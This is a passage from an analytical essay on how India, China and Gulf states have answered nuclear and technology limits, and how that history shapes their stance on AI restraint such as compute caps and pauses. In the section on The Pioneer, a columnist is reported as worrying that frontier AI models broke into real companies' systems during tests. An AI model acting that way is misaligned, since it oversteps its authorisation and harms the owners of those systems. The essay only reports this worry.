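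In 1965, India and seven other non-aligned countries got the UN General Assembly to call for an "acceptable balance" of duties between nuclear and non-nuclear states. India wanted the nuclear powers to stop making bombs and begin reducing their stocks while other countries gave up the option of building any. Under the NPT, the other countries renounced the bomb at once, but the five nuclear powers promised only to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. India was objecting to specific terms of the treaty, and a lawyer from a country with no colonial past could have raised the same objection.

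Indian diplomats were even willing to accept some inequality. In 1967 V. C. Trivedi, India's delegate at the disarmament talks in Geneva, said that countries with civilian nuclear programmes could tolerate "a nuclear weapons apartheid" but not one in peaceful technology. He was objecting to a draft that would have banned peaceful nuclear explosions by non-nuclear states. The distinction was convenient for India because a peaceful nuclear explosive works much like a bomb. When India tested a nuclear device in 1974, it described the test as a peaceful explosion.

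By the 1990s India had still tested only once. In 1993 it co-sponsored a United Nations resolution for a comprehensive test ban, but perhaps only because a treaty seemed remote. In Outlook India's *The Pralay Mythology*, a discussion of the talks, one participant recalls the then foreign secretary saying there would be no treaty for at least a decade, and admits that "we had no intention of going along". In late 1995 American satellites spotted preparations for a test in the Rajasthan desert, and India held off under pressure from Washington.

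India refused to sign the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty when it was ready in 1996. Indian diplomats objected that it set no timetable for disarmament and let advanced countries keep improving their weapons in laboratories. For the first time in such talks, they also cited national security. Since late June, the draft had also required 44 named countries, including India, to ratify the treaty before it could take effect, which Indians saw as an attempt to pressure them into joining. After China promised in July to stop testing, Time's *No More Nukes?* (1996) called India the only real obstacle left.

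### "Against Nuclear Apartheid"

India tested five more nuclear devices on 11 and 13 May 1998, and Pakistan followed within weeks. Jaswant Singh, an adviser to Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee who became foreign minister later that year, put India's case to American readers in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (Singh, 1998). He used "nuclear apartheid" to mean two standards of national security, one for states that rely on nuclear deterrence and another for states that must do without it.

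Besides the five nuclear powers, his argument covers the dozens of countries, such as Japan, South Korea and the European members of NATO, that are protected by another country's nuclear weapons. Singh wrote that only Africa and southern Asia were outside this arrangement, and that only India lay between two nuclear powers that worked together. In his view, the permanent extension of the NPT had made the division irreversible, and India could accept either disarmament for everybody or "equal and legitimate security for all". He asked why deterrence would not work in India if it worked in the West.

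It is a strong argument against the countries that made the rules, but equal security, taken seriously, would entitle every country without an ally to build a bomb. Singh did not recommend that, and he complained at length about Pakistan's nuclear programme. He wanted other countries to accept India as a nuclear-weapon state, which he said was a fact and not "a status for others to grant". That would expand the privileged group from five countries to six or more without abolishing it.

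Singh insisted that India's motive was security. Just after the first tests, Vajpayee said much the same in a private letter to President Clinton, which the New York Times soon published. He named no countries but clearly meant China, the nuclear-armed neighbour that had attacked India in 1962, and Pakistan, which China had helped to arm. China did help Pakistan's nuclear programme, as Medeiros documents. The help included a sale of ring magnets for enriching uranium, which led to a dispute with Washington in 1996, four years after China joined the NPT. So for India the treaty's unfairness was practical as well as symbolic, because one of the states it privileged was helping India's enemy.

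Indian critics did not accept this account. A commentary in Himal Southasian argued that India was safer in 1998 than ten years earlier, thanks to better relations with China and other neighbours, and that talk of nuclear apartheid had nothing to do with the real reasons for testing. Vajpayee's Hindu nationalist party had long wanted the bomb and had just come to power, although earlier governments had already made it possible to test at short notice. The Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* attributes the tests to Indian leaders' belief that security required nuclear weapons and to a public "thirst for international recognition". It suggests that another government might well have tested sooner or later. In Brookings' *Engaging India* (2016), Strobe Talbott, the American diplomat who negotiated with Singh after the tests, traces the decision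 to test to a long quarrel over the non-proliferation rules.

In what may be the most revealing part of his essay, Singh then offered that India would stop testing and turn its moratorium into a legal commitment. Since India now accepted the substance of the test ban treaty, he wrote, "all that remains is its actual signature". India never signed, but when Singh made this offer the treaty was no less discriminatory than it had been in 1996. The main change was that India now had the test results it wanted.

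### The 2008 waiver and the fourth group

India's 1974 nuclear test had led the main exporters of nuclear technology to form the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates their export rules. From 1992 the group refused most nuclear sales to countries that did not open all their nuclear facilities to inspection, exempting the five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the treaty. India would not open all its facilities because some of them made material for bombs.

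In 2005 the United States offered India a nuclear deal, largely because it wanted a stronger partner in Asia as China rose. India agreed to separate its civilian and military facilities and to put 14 of the 22 reactors it had built or was building under international inspection. It also promised to tighten its export controls and continue its moratorium on testing. In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group gave India a waiver from its rule. China raised doubts late in the talks but did not block the decision. India could now buy reactors and uranium while keeping its weapons, though the NPT still did not count it as a nuclear-weapon state.

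The waiver was itself discriminatory, since it applied only to India, and Pakistan asked for the same treatment without success. India had objected for forty years to rules that made exceptions for a few countries, but it readily accepted an exception for itself. A defender of India could answer that the two countries had not earned the same treatment, because Pakistan's chief enrichment scientist had sold nuclear technology abroad and India had not. That is a reasonable answer, but it replaces the demand for identical rules with a demand that rules take good behaviour into account.

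India then joined three other export control groups: the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2016, the Wassenaar Arrangement on conventional arms and dual-use goods in 2017, and the Australia Group on chemical and biological materials in 2018. This gave India a say in what other countries could buy, after decades in which members of these groups had kept sensitive goods from it. India also applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2016. That group decides by consensus, and China objected that India had not joined the NPT. Chinese diplomats asked for a "non-discriminatory" rule for all countries outside the treaty, which would in practice tie India's entry to Pakistan's.

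So China now defends the treaty it used to call unequal, and appeals to equal treatment to keep India out of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. China itself applied to the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2004, but the members, led by the United States, did not let it in. That group also works by consensus, so India gained a veto over China's entry when it joined in 2016, the same year China used its veto against India in the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

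### Inequality, rank and threats

Neither country's colonial history changed between 1963 and 1998, but their answers did, and usually in step with what a limit would cost them.

| Limit | China | India |
|---|---|---|
| Partial test ban, 1963 | Preparing its first test: refused | Planning no test: signed |
| NPT, 1968 | Inside the cut-off, but shut out of the UN: refused | Outside the cut-off, with a nuclear-armed rival: refused |
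| NPT, 1992 | Inside the cut-off, and seeking to end its isolation: joined | Outside the cut-off, with one test: stayed out |
| Comprehensive test ban, 1996 | 45 tests: signed | One test: refused |
| Testing moratorium, 1998 | Already announced its own | Six tests: announced one |

On this evidence, both states objected mainly to their own place in an unequal system. Once China had a comfortable place in it, it stopped calling the NPT unequal, and India accepted an exception in its own favour in 2008. But the dislike of inequality was at least partly sincere. India joined the bans on biological and chemical weapons, which allow no country to keep such arms, and Singh cited them as the kind of treaty India would accept. Chemical weapons were much less useful to India than nuclear ones, though, so those treaties were easier to accept.

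Security concerns can explain most of the refusals without a grievance narrative. China built its bomb while under threat from the United States and kept it while under threat from the Soviet Union. India wanted the option of a bomb because China had one, and Pakistan wanted one because of India. Pakistan said for years that it would join the NPT if India did, which suggests that its objection was not to the treaty's division between nuclear and non-nuclear states. Israel also stayed out for security reasons, which were unrelated to having missed an industrial revolution.

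Colonial grievance is a poor predictor of whether a country rejected the NPT. Algeria had fought a terrible war for independence from France, which tested its first atomic bombs in the Algerian desert, but it joined the treaty in January 1995 as a state without nuclear weapons. Indonesia, which had also fought for independence from a colonial power, ratified in 1979. Dozens of countries with good reason to resent the European empires accepted this lower status, but few of them had recently fought a neighbour that had the bomb or was trying to get it.

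But threats do not explain why China spent two decades outside a treaty that would have protected its privileged position, or why it signed a test ban that left it behind other nuclear powers. Those decisions make more sense given China's memories of exclusion and desire for respect. It probably helped that neither decision put China's existing weapons at risk. India faced a larger sacrifice, since joining the NPT meant giving up the bomb while China kept its own. Both India's grievance and the threat it faced were reasons to refuse.

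## How does India's experience of colonial rule and technology denial enter its AI policy?

Narendra Modi, India's prime minister since 2014, says India was never in a position to take part in the first three industrial revolutions. Britain ruled the country during the first two, and during the third, he said in a 2018 speech reported by ThePrint, India was "struggling with challenges of just attained independence". He named AI among the technologies that would make the fourth different. The government magazine New India Samachar quotes a blunter version, in which India "was a slave" during the first two. By October 2024 India was "no longer a slave" and was ready for the next revolution, Keshri reported in *We are ready with our belts tightened for India 4.0*.

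Modi draws a lesson close to the one that Chinese pupils learn. He said India cannot miss the fourth industrial revolution because such "repeated opportunities" will not come again, according to Lokmat Times' *India cannot miss 4th industrial revolution, opportunity won't come again* (2022). But he does not always blame Britain for India missing the earlier revolutions. Two months before, he had said only that India may have missed them "due to various factors", according to Swarajya's *India Has The Potential To Lead Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2022).

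Prime Minister Narendra Modi blames past Indian governments for the country's late start in semiconductors. *Major announcements by PM during his I-Day address*, PMIndia's official summary of his August 2025 Independence Day speech, says he described the chip factories India planned fifty or sixty years ago as "killed at birth". Lokmat Times reports that he attributed the lost decades to the inactivity of past governments, and New India Samachar (2025) reports that he accused them of "missing the bus". The Congress party, his main opponent, ran most of those governments, so blaming them is also an attack on a rival. His claim that the factories were killed at birth isn't quite accurate, because a state company was making chips near Chandigarh by the mid-1980s and continued until a fire destroyed most of the plant in 1989.

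Modi told the chip story again in August 2026. *80th Independence Day Hon'ble PM Speech Highlights*, from the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser (PSA), records that he also warned India against becoming merely a market for the world and promised AI training for 10 million young people. He attributes no wrongdoing to foreigners in the chip story, and his remedy is to build quickly.

### What British rule did to Indian industry

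Economic historians agree that India's share of world industry collapsed under British rule, but they dispute how far Britain caused it. Paul Bairoch estimated that the subcontinent made about a quarter of the world's manufactures in 1750 and less than 2 percent in 1900. Much of that fall reflects new factories in Europe and America, which would have reduced India's share even if its output had held steady. David Clingingsmith and Jeffrey Williamson, in *Deindustrialization in 18th and 19th Century India* (2008), argue that the decline began before cheap British cloth arrived. They blame the break-up of the Mughal empire and a run of droughts, which raised grain prices and weavers' wages. Tirthankar Roy emphasises that many handloom weavers stayed in business.

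The complaint against Britain is stronger for the later nineteenth century, when Bombay had modern cotton mills. In 1896 the colonial government taxed their cloth at 3.5 percent, the same rate as its tariff on imported cloth, to keep Lancashire from losing its Indian customers. Germany and the United States were protecting their industries at the time, and an independent India could have done the same. It might still not have industrialised, since China kept its own government and missed the same revolutions.

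### A supercomputer and a rocket engine

Technology denial is the Indian term for foreign refusals to sell India nuclear, space and computing technology. The nuclear refusals followed India's 1974 test. The two other cases Indians cite most often involve a computer and a rocket engine.

In the mid-1980s India wanted to buy a Cray X-MP/24, one of the fastest computers in the world, mainly to forecast the monsoon. American officials worried that Indian scientists would also use it to design nuclear weapons, or that its secrets would reach the Soviet Union, India's main arms supplier. In 1987 the United States agreed to sell only a weaker model, with conditions on its use. Popular accounts tend to leave out this sale. In 1988 the Indian government set up a centre in Pune to build its own supercomputer, and in 1991 the centre finished the PARAM 8000, which got its speed from many modest processors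 working in parallel. India got round the American refusal partly by buying those processors from a British company, Inmos.

India took much longer to build its own cryogenic rocket engine. This type of engine burns liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen, which gives more thrust per kilogram of propellant than other fuels and lets a rocket carry heavy satellites to high orbits. In January 1991 the Indian space agency, ISRO, signed a contract with the Soviet agency Glavkosmos for engines and the know-how to make them. The United States said the deal broke the rules of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of exporters that India had not yet joined, and in May 1992 it imposed two-year sanctions on both agencies. Indian engineers replied that such an engine makes a poor weapon, because crews have to load the fuel shortly before launch and it keeps boiling away. Russia needed American goodwill,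 so in 1993 it agreed to sell finished engines but not the know-how. India first flew a Russian engine in 2001, and its own did not work in flight until January 2014.

Indian officials generally tell these stories as proof that denial makes the country stronger. Pankaj Saran, a retired diplomat who runs the research centre NatStrat, does so in his foreword to a report on AI by Waslekar, Futehally and Kutty (2026). He writes that India's success in space, atomic energy and vaccines shows it can produce advanced technology "with limited resources". Subrahmanyam Jaishankar, the foreign minister, calls the government's self-reliance programmes "the building blocks of a foreign policy", according to Hindustan Times' *Chips, AI, and factories* (2026).

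The supercomputer supports this optimism fairly well. The engine supports it less, since India took about twenty years to build one after Russia withdrew the know-how. India could tolerate that delay because it could pay others to launch its satellites. A similar delay in AI, where a model can look dated within a year, would mean missing the revolution.

### The February summit

On 19 February 2026 Modi addressed the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the first of the global AI summits to be held in the Global South. In the official text from PMIndia, he spoke of sparks from stone, the first writing and the first wireless signals, but did not mention colonial rule or the revolutions India missed. He compared AI to nuclear power, which can destroy or help, without mentioning the treaty or the refusals that followed it. He used GPS, the American navigation system, as his example of a helpful machine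 that leaves the final decision to people, although many Indians believe that Washington refused to share GPS data during India's 1999 war with Pakistan.

"India does not see fear in AI," he said. "India sees fortune in AI." He complained that some countries and companies treat AI as a "strategic asset" to develop in secret, and said India wants open code and AI as a "Global Common Good". One of the five principles he set out is national sovereignty, meaning that data should belong to whoever generates it.

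Foreign leaders and the heads of the big AI companies were in the audience, and Modi ended by inviting them to design and develop in India. A host looking for investors has little reason to bring up slavery, so the omission reflects the occasion more than his beliefs. Still, it shows that he can set the grievance aside when raising it would hinder his aims.

More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the New Delhi Declaration at the end of the summit. It is voluntary and mostly about spreading AI's benefits and the resources for building it, so no signatory had to slow down. India's ambassador to the United Nations drew on the summit in June, when he told the UN's new scientific panel on AI that developing countries should not be "merely consumers" of the technology. Parvathaneni (2026), in *Interactive dialogue by the co-chairs of the Independent International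 Scientific Panel*, also said that the risks deserved rigorous study but should not become the panel's "sole focus", and that the panel should avoid prescribing policy. A panel that followed this advice could report that frontier models were dangerous but could not recommend limiting them.

### India and the slowdown calls

India also hosted the September 2026 summit of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China, Russia, Brazil and South Africa. The leaders' declaration called for AI access, safety, security and cooperation but offered no restraint on frontier development (MK, 2026, *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*). Diplomats had probably settled most of the wording before Dario Amodei published his essay on 12 September, so little of it is likely to be a response to him.

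The Indian government does not seem to have replied directly to calls to slow frontier AI. In CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026), analysts say that India is not yet pushing the AI frontier and has more immediate concerns about spreading the technology and managing its consequences. A slowdown would require little of India because it doesn't build frontier models, and for the same reason it has none to offer in return.

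Jaishankar had two good opportunities to answer in New York that month. He told ministers from the Global South that AI must not create new divides, as Hindustan Times' *AI must not create new divides, Jaishankar tells Global South* (2026) reports. On 26 September he told the General Assembly that every nation had a right to shape its own AI ecosystem, with its own models. The long extracts from that speech in webindia123's *EAM Jaishankar highlights AI role in human empowerment at UNGA* (2026) do not mention a slowdown. He said technology had become "a source of anxiety", but the misuse he described was bias and a loss of mutual respect.

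The speech also contained a grievance, against China as well as the West. Jaishankar said that "non-market practices and market denial" were undermining the Global South's right to industrialise. Diplomats usually say "non-market practices" when they mean Chinese subsidies and overproduction. Xi Jinping speaks of a right to development that America violates, and Jaishankar used very similar language at least partly against China, so resentment of an old injury by one country can evidently support a complaint about another.

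In *India's Priorities Paper for 81st UNGA*, the Permanent Mission of India insists on the "primacy of Member States" in any framework for AI. That leaves little room for a few American executives to set the pace, but it would not rule out a limit that governments negotiated. India has also told its own officials to prepare for systems that get "out of control", which its AI guidelines of November 2025 list as a risk to manage, according to Waslekar and colleagues. They add that Indian scholars are often less worried than the government and fear that talk of extreme risks will distract from access and affordability.

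### The abstention on resolution 80/23

In late 2025 India had to take a position on restraining AI in nuclear command, control and communications, the systems nuclear powers rely on to receive warnings and order strikes. Militaries are considering how AI could speed these systems up, and UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), addresses that prospect. Ballawar (2026), in *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI*, lists the dangers the resolution identifies: people trusting machines too readily, malfunctions, hacking and less time to decide. The resolution urges governments to keep humans in control and to publish policies saying so. Like most General Assembly resolutions, it isn't binding.

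India abstained. In the Permanent Mission of India's *India’s Explanation of Vote (POST-VOTING)* (2025), its diplomats said that humans would take any decision to use nuclear weapons, which is the resolution's main request. But they called the subject very complex and in need of more deliberation, said that AI might improve such systems, and objected that a technology as a whole "should not be stigmatized". They gave no other reasons and did not mention discrimination, the NPT or colonial rule.

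Ballawar, who used to work in the foreign ministry's policy planning division, thinks the vote also reflected India's fear that the resolution would "risk codifying asymmetric obligations" for nuclear-armed states outside the NPT. That would fit India's record, but its diplomats did not make this argument when they explained their vote on AI. The same diplomats had made similar objections in the same UN committee a few days earlier. In the Permanent Mission of India's *India’s Explanation of Vote (PRE-VOTING)* (2025), they called for "non-discriminatory" disarmament, rejected the NPT again, and said that India's standing as a nuclear-weapon state was not "a status for others to grant", which repeats word for word what Jaswant Singh wrote in 1998. Since they were so ready to use the argument there, its absence from the AI explanation probably means that it was not the main reason for the vote.

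The other votes suggest a simpler explanation, which is that nuclear-armed states would rather not discuss the systems that control their arsenals. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, counts 118 states in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. No state with nuclear weapons voted in favour. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, while China and Pakistan abstained with India. Britain and France objected more strongly than India did, and they have no history of colonial humiliation to explain their votes.

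India does not reject every text on military AI. In the same session, it voted for a broader resolution on the subject and abstained only on two paragraphs, because it does not accept that human rights law governs armed conflict, according to the Permanent Mission of India's *India’s Explanations of Vote (POST VOTING)* (2025). The word "stigmatized" may still partly reflect India's experience of technology denial. Exporters refused India the rocket engine on the grounds that it could be used in a missile, and a country with that experience will be wary of texts that mark a general-purpose technology as dangerous.

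### A compute cap as an inverse NPT

The most detailed Indian proposal for AI restraint comes from outside the government. In July 2025 Sundeep Waslekar, who heads the Strategic Foresight Group, a Mumbai think tank, proposed that India rally the Global South behind an "AI of Humanity Agreement". No developer could use more than 10^28 operations to train a model or more than 10^21 to run one (inference). Auditors would check compliance, and the cap would last ten years, with reviews every five. In *India's AI Gambit*, Waslekar calls the agreement an "inverse" Non-Proliferation Treaty. Unlike the original treaty, it would set the same cap for everyone, and only the leaders in AI are close to reaching it.

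He says the cap is 100,000 times what India's language models use, which puts those models at about 10^23 operations. That figure is plausible. A common rule of thumb estimates the operations needed for training by multiplying a model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) by the number of words or word-pieces it learns from, and then by six. For a modest model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion word-pieces, this gives 8.4 × 10^22 operations.

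Which countries the cap would bind depends on how many chips each has. Waslekar and colleagues give each country's stock in late 2025, counting the American and Chinese stocks in H100-class chips. Such a chip can do about 10^15 operations a second, and a large training run typically gets perhaps 40 percent of that. The table shows how long each country would need to reach 10^28 operations if it used all its chips for a single run, assuming India's chips are equally good.

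| Country | Chips, late 2025 | Time to reach the cap |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 850,000 | About 11 months |
| China | 110,000 | About 7 years |
| India | 38,000 | About 21 years |

The American figure is probably much too low, since Nvidia had sold several million chips of this class by then. All three stockpiles have since grown, but the ranking is right. For years, the cap would not constrain India, and Waslekar acknowledges that capital, energy, hardware and talent are more likely to hold the country back.

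The leaders are much closer to the cap. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in the same month as Waslekar's essay, took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train. That was a twentieth of the cap and the largest known run at the time, though companies rarely publish such figures for their newest models. The largest runs had been growing four- or fivefold a year, and at that pace they would reach about 4 × 10^27 by December 2026 and pass the cap around the middle of 2027. A shortage of chips or power could delay this. If the extrapolation is roughly right, a cap that looked generous in 2025 would start to restrict the largest runs before diplomats could finish negotiating it.

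The cap has technical weaknesses as well. Epoch AI has estimated that better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, by the first review after five years, 10^28 operations would achieve what took about 180 times as many when the cap began. The limit on inference is also unclear, because Waslekar doesn't say whether it applies to a task, a second or a model's whole lifetime. A per-task limit would let a model with a trillion active parameters produce about 500 million word-pieces, a ceiling most users would never reach but a large team of AI agents might. A per-second limit would let a company run about a million H100 chips at full capacity.

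The plan would stop American companies first, so American negotiators could call it discriminatory in effect. Those companies would lose the prospect of a longer lead, but they would keep everything they had built and could continue training up to the ceiling. Waslekar offers other countries incentives to join, including a shared international laboratory modelled on the ITER fusion project and training centres in India, Brazil and South Africa.

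Most people who link AI to past exclusion conclude that their country must speed up. Waslekar uses India's oldest grievance about nuclear weapons to argue for a limit, so such a history does not have to lead to a refusal of restraint. His proposal is weaker evidence that the grievance led him to support a limit, because any country so far behind would gain from one that only the leaders can reach. China similarly had little to lose from the disarmament plan it proposed in 1963. Waslekar's plan is at least more acceptable to the leaders than China's was, because they would not have to give up what they have.

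In their 2026 report, he and his co-authors also complicate the idea that missed revolutions guide Indian policy. They write that AI investors in America and China compare AI with the industrial revolution, while Indian policymakers compare it with India's own digital revolution, the spread of cheap mobile data and electronic payments. If so, despite the prime minister's Independence Day speeches, the people who run India's AI programme are thinking more about a recent success than an old defeat.

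### The case for a pause in *The Pioneer*

Calls in September 2026 to slow AI development gave Indian supporters of restraint a chance to make their case. On 14 September, Mithun MK argued in the Delhi newspaper *The Pioneer* that India should seek a temporary pause in frontier AI development. He was worried that OpenAI and Anthropic models had already broken into real companies' systems during tests, and he thought no government should wait for the worst case or base its policy on predictions of extinction.

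MK wants independent evaluators inside the frontier companies, with access to their training systems and incident reports. Governments would agree on capability thresholds that trigger more tests or a temporary halt, with a fixed date for reviewing the agreement. He also insists that a pause must not help American and Chinese companies keep their lead. So he says India should also ask for wider access to AI, public computing and systems in local languages, because otherwise a pause "would merely freeze the existing hierarchy".

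This answers the complaint about frozen leads differently from Waslekar's cap. Like the red lines that Chinese scientists signed in 2024, a capability threshold leaves latecomers free to catch up, but they will not catch up by much if the pause is short. Access to existing models would help them sooner, and the leaders would give up less by granting it than by forgoing their next generation. MK criticises his own government, which he says has built forums and declarations around AI without ever arguing that some progress may need to slow. *Ahimsa against extinction* (2026), an October column in Business Standard, likewise argues that India "cannot be a bystander to superintelligence". *Ahimsa* is the Indian principle of non-violence. These are opinion pieces, and there is little sign so far that ministers have taken up the idea.

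### American chips and American money

India's AI plans depend on the companies that a cap on training runs would stop first. Waslekar and colleagues estimate that Indian public and private sources could supply about $20 billion in the second half of the decade, against roughly $1 trillion in the United States. In the last three months of 2025, Google and Microsoft alone announced investments of $32.5 billion in India, largely for data centres, which will mostly run on American chip designs. A cap would not stop companies from building these data centres, since Indian customers need them to use AI. But a government that led a campaign to bind Google and Microsoft probably could not count on their support, or Washington's.

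The three-tier chip rule, which Washington withdrew in 2025, was the closest India came to a new case of technology denial in AI. On 20 February 2026, the day after Modi's summit speech, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that coordinates supply chains for chips, AI and critical minerals. India had earlier chosen to join the export control groups as well.

In a speech to the Global Technology Summit in New Delhi on 3 December, Jaishankar said that governments and a few institutions guarded the important breakthroughs in the age of nuclear and space technology. Now, he said, there is "no Sputnik moment", because companies sell technology widely and open-source developers give it away. He called the result an "unstable equilibrium", in which even Yemen's Houthi rebels can use AI to make up for their lack of resources, according to Open Magazine's *AI, innovation and geopolitics*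 (2026).

If he is right, foreign refusals should hurt India less than they did in 1993. Restraint would also be harder to enforce, since careful governments could not keep a dangerous capability to themselves for long. His description fits the use of AI better than the training of the most capable models, which still requires chips that only a few companies can make. He seems to know this, because in Hindustan Times' *AI to reshape global order, India needs stronger capabilities, trusted partnerships* (2026) he advised India to build capability at home and find trusted partners abroad. Washington's November rule left India off its list of countries that newly need licences for advanced chips, and India has good reason to stay off it.

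## What do Gulf states say they missed, and what limits have they accepted?

Omar Al Olama, whom the United Arab Emirates (UAE) made the world's first minister for AI in 2017, says the Middle East fell behind Europe because the Ottoman sultan Selim I refused to allow the printing press. Johannes Gutenberg was printing with movable type in Germany by the 1450s. "We overregulated a technology, which was the printing press," Al Olama told a business conference in Abu Dhabi in November 2023. "The Middle East banned it for 200 years."

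In *World's first AI minister likens risk of overregulation to calligraphers*, Hetzner (2023) reports that Al Olama gave three reasons for the ban on the printing press and compared them to today's worries about AI. Calligraphers feared for their jobs. Religious scholars expected people to print fake Qurans, which he likened to misinformation. The sultan's advisers did not know what the press would do, so they proposed to ban it, "see what happens to other societies, and then reconsider".

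That last piece of advice sounds a lot like a national pause on AI. But Al Olama was open to some regulation. He wanted governments to train officials who could regulate AI well, and he said workers whose jobs AI disrupts should be able to retrain or retire early.

Al Olama's story describes a harm and draws a lesson from it, but blames nobody outside the region. Bernard Lewis distinguished between asking "What did we do wrong?" and "Who did this to us?", and Al Olama asks the first. A government that believes him will worry mostly about its own regulators. Foreigners appear in the story only as people who had a useful machine, so if they attach conditions to selling the next one, the government can weigh those conditions against the machine's usefulness. Al Olama's history gives officials no reason to resent an American inspector in a data centre, whereas a Chinese official who grew up learning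 about the Opium Wars has one.

The UAE could instead tell a story about Britain. British forces attacked its coast in 1809 and 1819, calling the inhabitants pirates, and Britain then controlled the sheikhdoms' foreign relations until 1971. Sultan al-Qasimi, the ruler of Sharjah, one of the seven emirates, disputed the British account in *The Myth of Arab Piracy in the Gulf* (1986). Al Olama drew his lesson from the Ottomans, who never governed that coast.

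### Did the sultans ban printing?

The traditional account does include a ban. According to a Princeton University newsletter (2009), imperial edicts of 1485 and 1515 forbade Muslims to print in Arabic script. This ban was narrower than the one Al Olama describes, because it left other communities free to print. Jewish refugees from Spain were printing Hebrew books in Istanbul by the 1490s, and Armenian and Greek presses followed. The newsletter adds that in 1588 Sultan Murad III authorised imports of Arabic books printed in Europe.

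Kathryn Schwartz, a historian of printing in the Middle East, doubted that Ottoman sultans had banned printing. *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (Schwartz, 2017) describes the ban as a rumour that began in early modern Europe. The French royal cosmographer André Thevet published a version in 1584, and historians have not found the decrees he described. Ottoman writers adopted the story in the nineteenth century, and historians established it in the twentieth. Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?* (2023) quotes her conclusion that the sources "do not support the notion that the sultans banned printing". She thought the story gave European scholars a way to express their sense that the Ottomans were inadequate. If she is right, a story Middle Easterners use to blame their own rulers came from Europeans, much as China's saying about backwardness came from Stalin.

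Muslims in the empire did take up the printing press late. Ibrahim Müteferrika opened the first Turkish Muslim printing house in Istanbul in 1727, with the support of Sultan Ahmed III. Titleman's *Mobility, Change, and A Shared History* lists the usual explanations: decrees, opposition from scribes, a weak market for printed books and the difficulty of printing Arabic script. Most Arabic letters join their neighbours and change shape according to their position in a word, so a printer needs several times as many pieces of type as for Latin script, and the pieces have to fit together without visible gaps. In a volume edited by Reese (2022), Titus Nemeth discusses this kind of craft problem, which he thinks historians have overlooked.

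The sultan's enthusiastic permission in 1727 was plainly not enough to establish printing, which is awkward for Al Olama. In his decree, the sultan listed as many as ten benefits of printing and expected books to "become numerous", according to Ayalon in *The Arabic Print Revolution*. But Müteferrika's press produced only 17 titles in his lifetime, and Ayalon writes that printing in the Turkish and Arabic parts of the empire began in earnest only in the following century.

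Richardson (2022) argues in *Roma in the Medieval Islamic World* that the region had its own print culture long before 1727. Craftsmen in medieval Egypt, for example, printed amulets from carved or cast blocks.

Al Olama is partly right. Müteferrika had to ask for permission, and the decree did not let him print religious books, which were in greatest demand. Some economists still think that sultans held printing back because it would have weakened the religious scholars who gave them legitimacy. *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition* (2023) reopens the question of what scholars and scribes did, starting partly from Schwartz's work. But the evidence for a 200-year ban is poor, and the claim that it made the Middle East lose its lead is even weaker, because the great age of Arabic mathematics was centuries before Gutenberg.

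If type, skills and demand were the main obstacles to printing, the lesson for AI would be to train engineers and make models work well in Arabic, and light regulation would matter less. Even as Al Olama tells it, the story is about one region that stopped while the press was "adopted everywhere on Earth", so it has no bearing on a pause that everyone joins.

People in the Emirates have a more direct memory of a technology that ruined their main industry. The coast depended on pearl diving until Japanese growers learned to cultivate pearls, and the trade collapsed around 1930. Local regulation did not cause the collapse, and a ruler could not have prevented it.

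### The fuel supplier

Saudi officials usually describe their country as having powered the industrial age rather than missed it. Abdullah Alswaha, the communications and technology minister, has told investors that the kingdom's energy fuelled the industrial age and that its computing will fuel the age of AI. Humain, the state-owned AI company that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched in May 2025, aims to become the world's third-largest provider of AI computing, after the United States and China.

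This is a flattering history. Coal powered the first industrial revolution and most of the second. American prospectors found oil in commercial quantities in Saudi Arabia only in 1938, so Saudi oil fuelled the boom after the Second World War. American companies also owned the oil business until the Saudi government bought them out between 1973 and 1980. That ownership could be a source of grievance, but the ministers who now want American chips don't mention it.

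The Saudis do have a self-critical story. When the crown prince announced his plan to diversify the economy in 2016, he said the country was addicted to oil and that this had held back its other industries. Like Al Olama, he blamed nobody abroad. Neither Gulf history is much of a grievance narrative by the definition used for China and India, since neither includes a wrong done by foreigners.

A supplier can still object to AI restraint for commercial reasons. A cap on data centres would limit Saudi sales of computing much as a limit on burning oil limits Saudi sales of fuel. Saudi Arabia has also spent decades limiting oil production with other exporters to keep the price up, so its officials know that a shared limit can be profitable. But that experience doesn't transfer well to AI, because Saudi Arabia can move the oil price by itself, while in AI it is a small producer that buys its essential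 equipment from abroad.

### Uranium enrichment

Nuclear power shows how the two countries respond when a foreign supplier asks them to give something up permanently. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 in uranium, to between 3 and 5 percent for most reactors and usually about 90 percent for bombs. The same machines can enrich uranium to either level, so the United States would like its customers to buy fuel rather than enrich uranium themselves.

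The UAE announced in a 2008 white paper that it would not enrich uranium, and Article 7 of its 2009 agreement with the United States made that policy a legal obligation. According to President Obama's message in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Agreement for Cooperation* (2009), no American partner had accepted such an obligation in an agreement of this type before. The UAE also had to bring into force the Additional Protocol, which gives international inspectors wider access, before American companies could get export licences. If the UAE enriched uranium, the United States could stop cooperating and demand its materials back.

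Emirati officials presented the arrangement as their own idea. The UAE Embassy's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation* says the country "voluntarily committed to the highest standards". In the embassy's *President Obama Advances US-UAE Bilateral Nuclear Energy Agreement*, Hamad Al Kaabi, then the UAE's representative to the International Atomic Energy Agency, called it "a model for utilizing peaceful nuclear energy". V. C. Trivedi, who told the Geneva talks in 1967 that India could not tolerate apartheid in peaceful technology, would have objected, because the United States kept its own enrichment plants.

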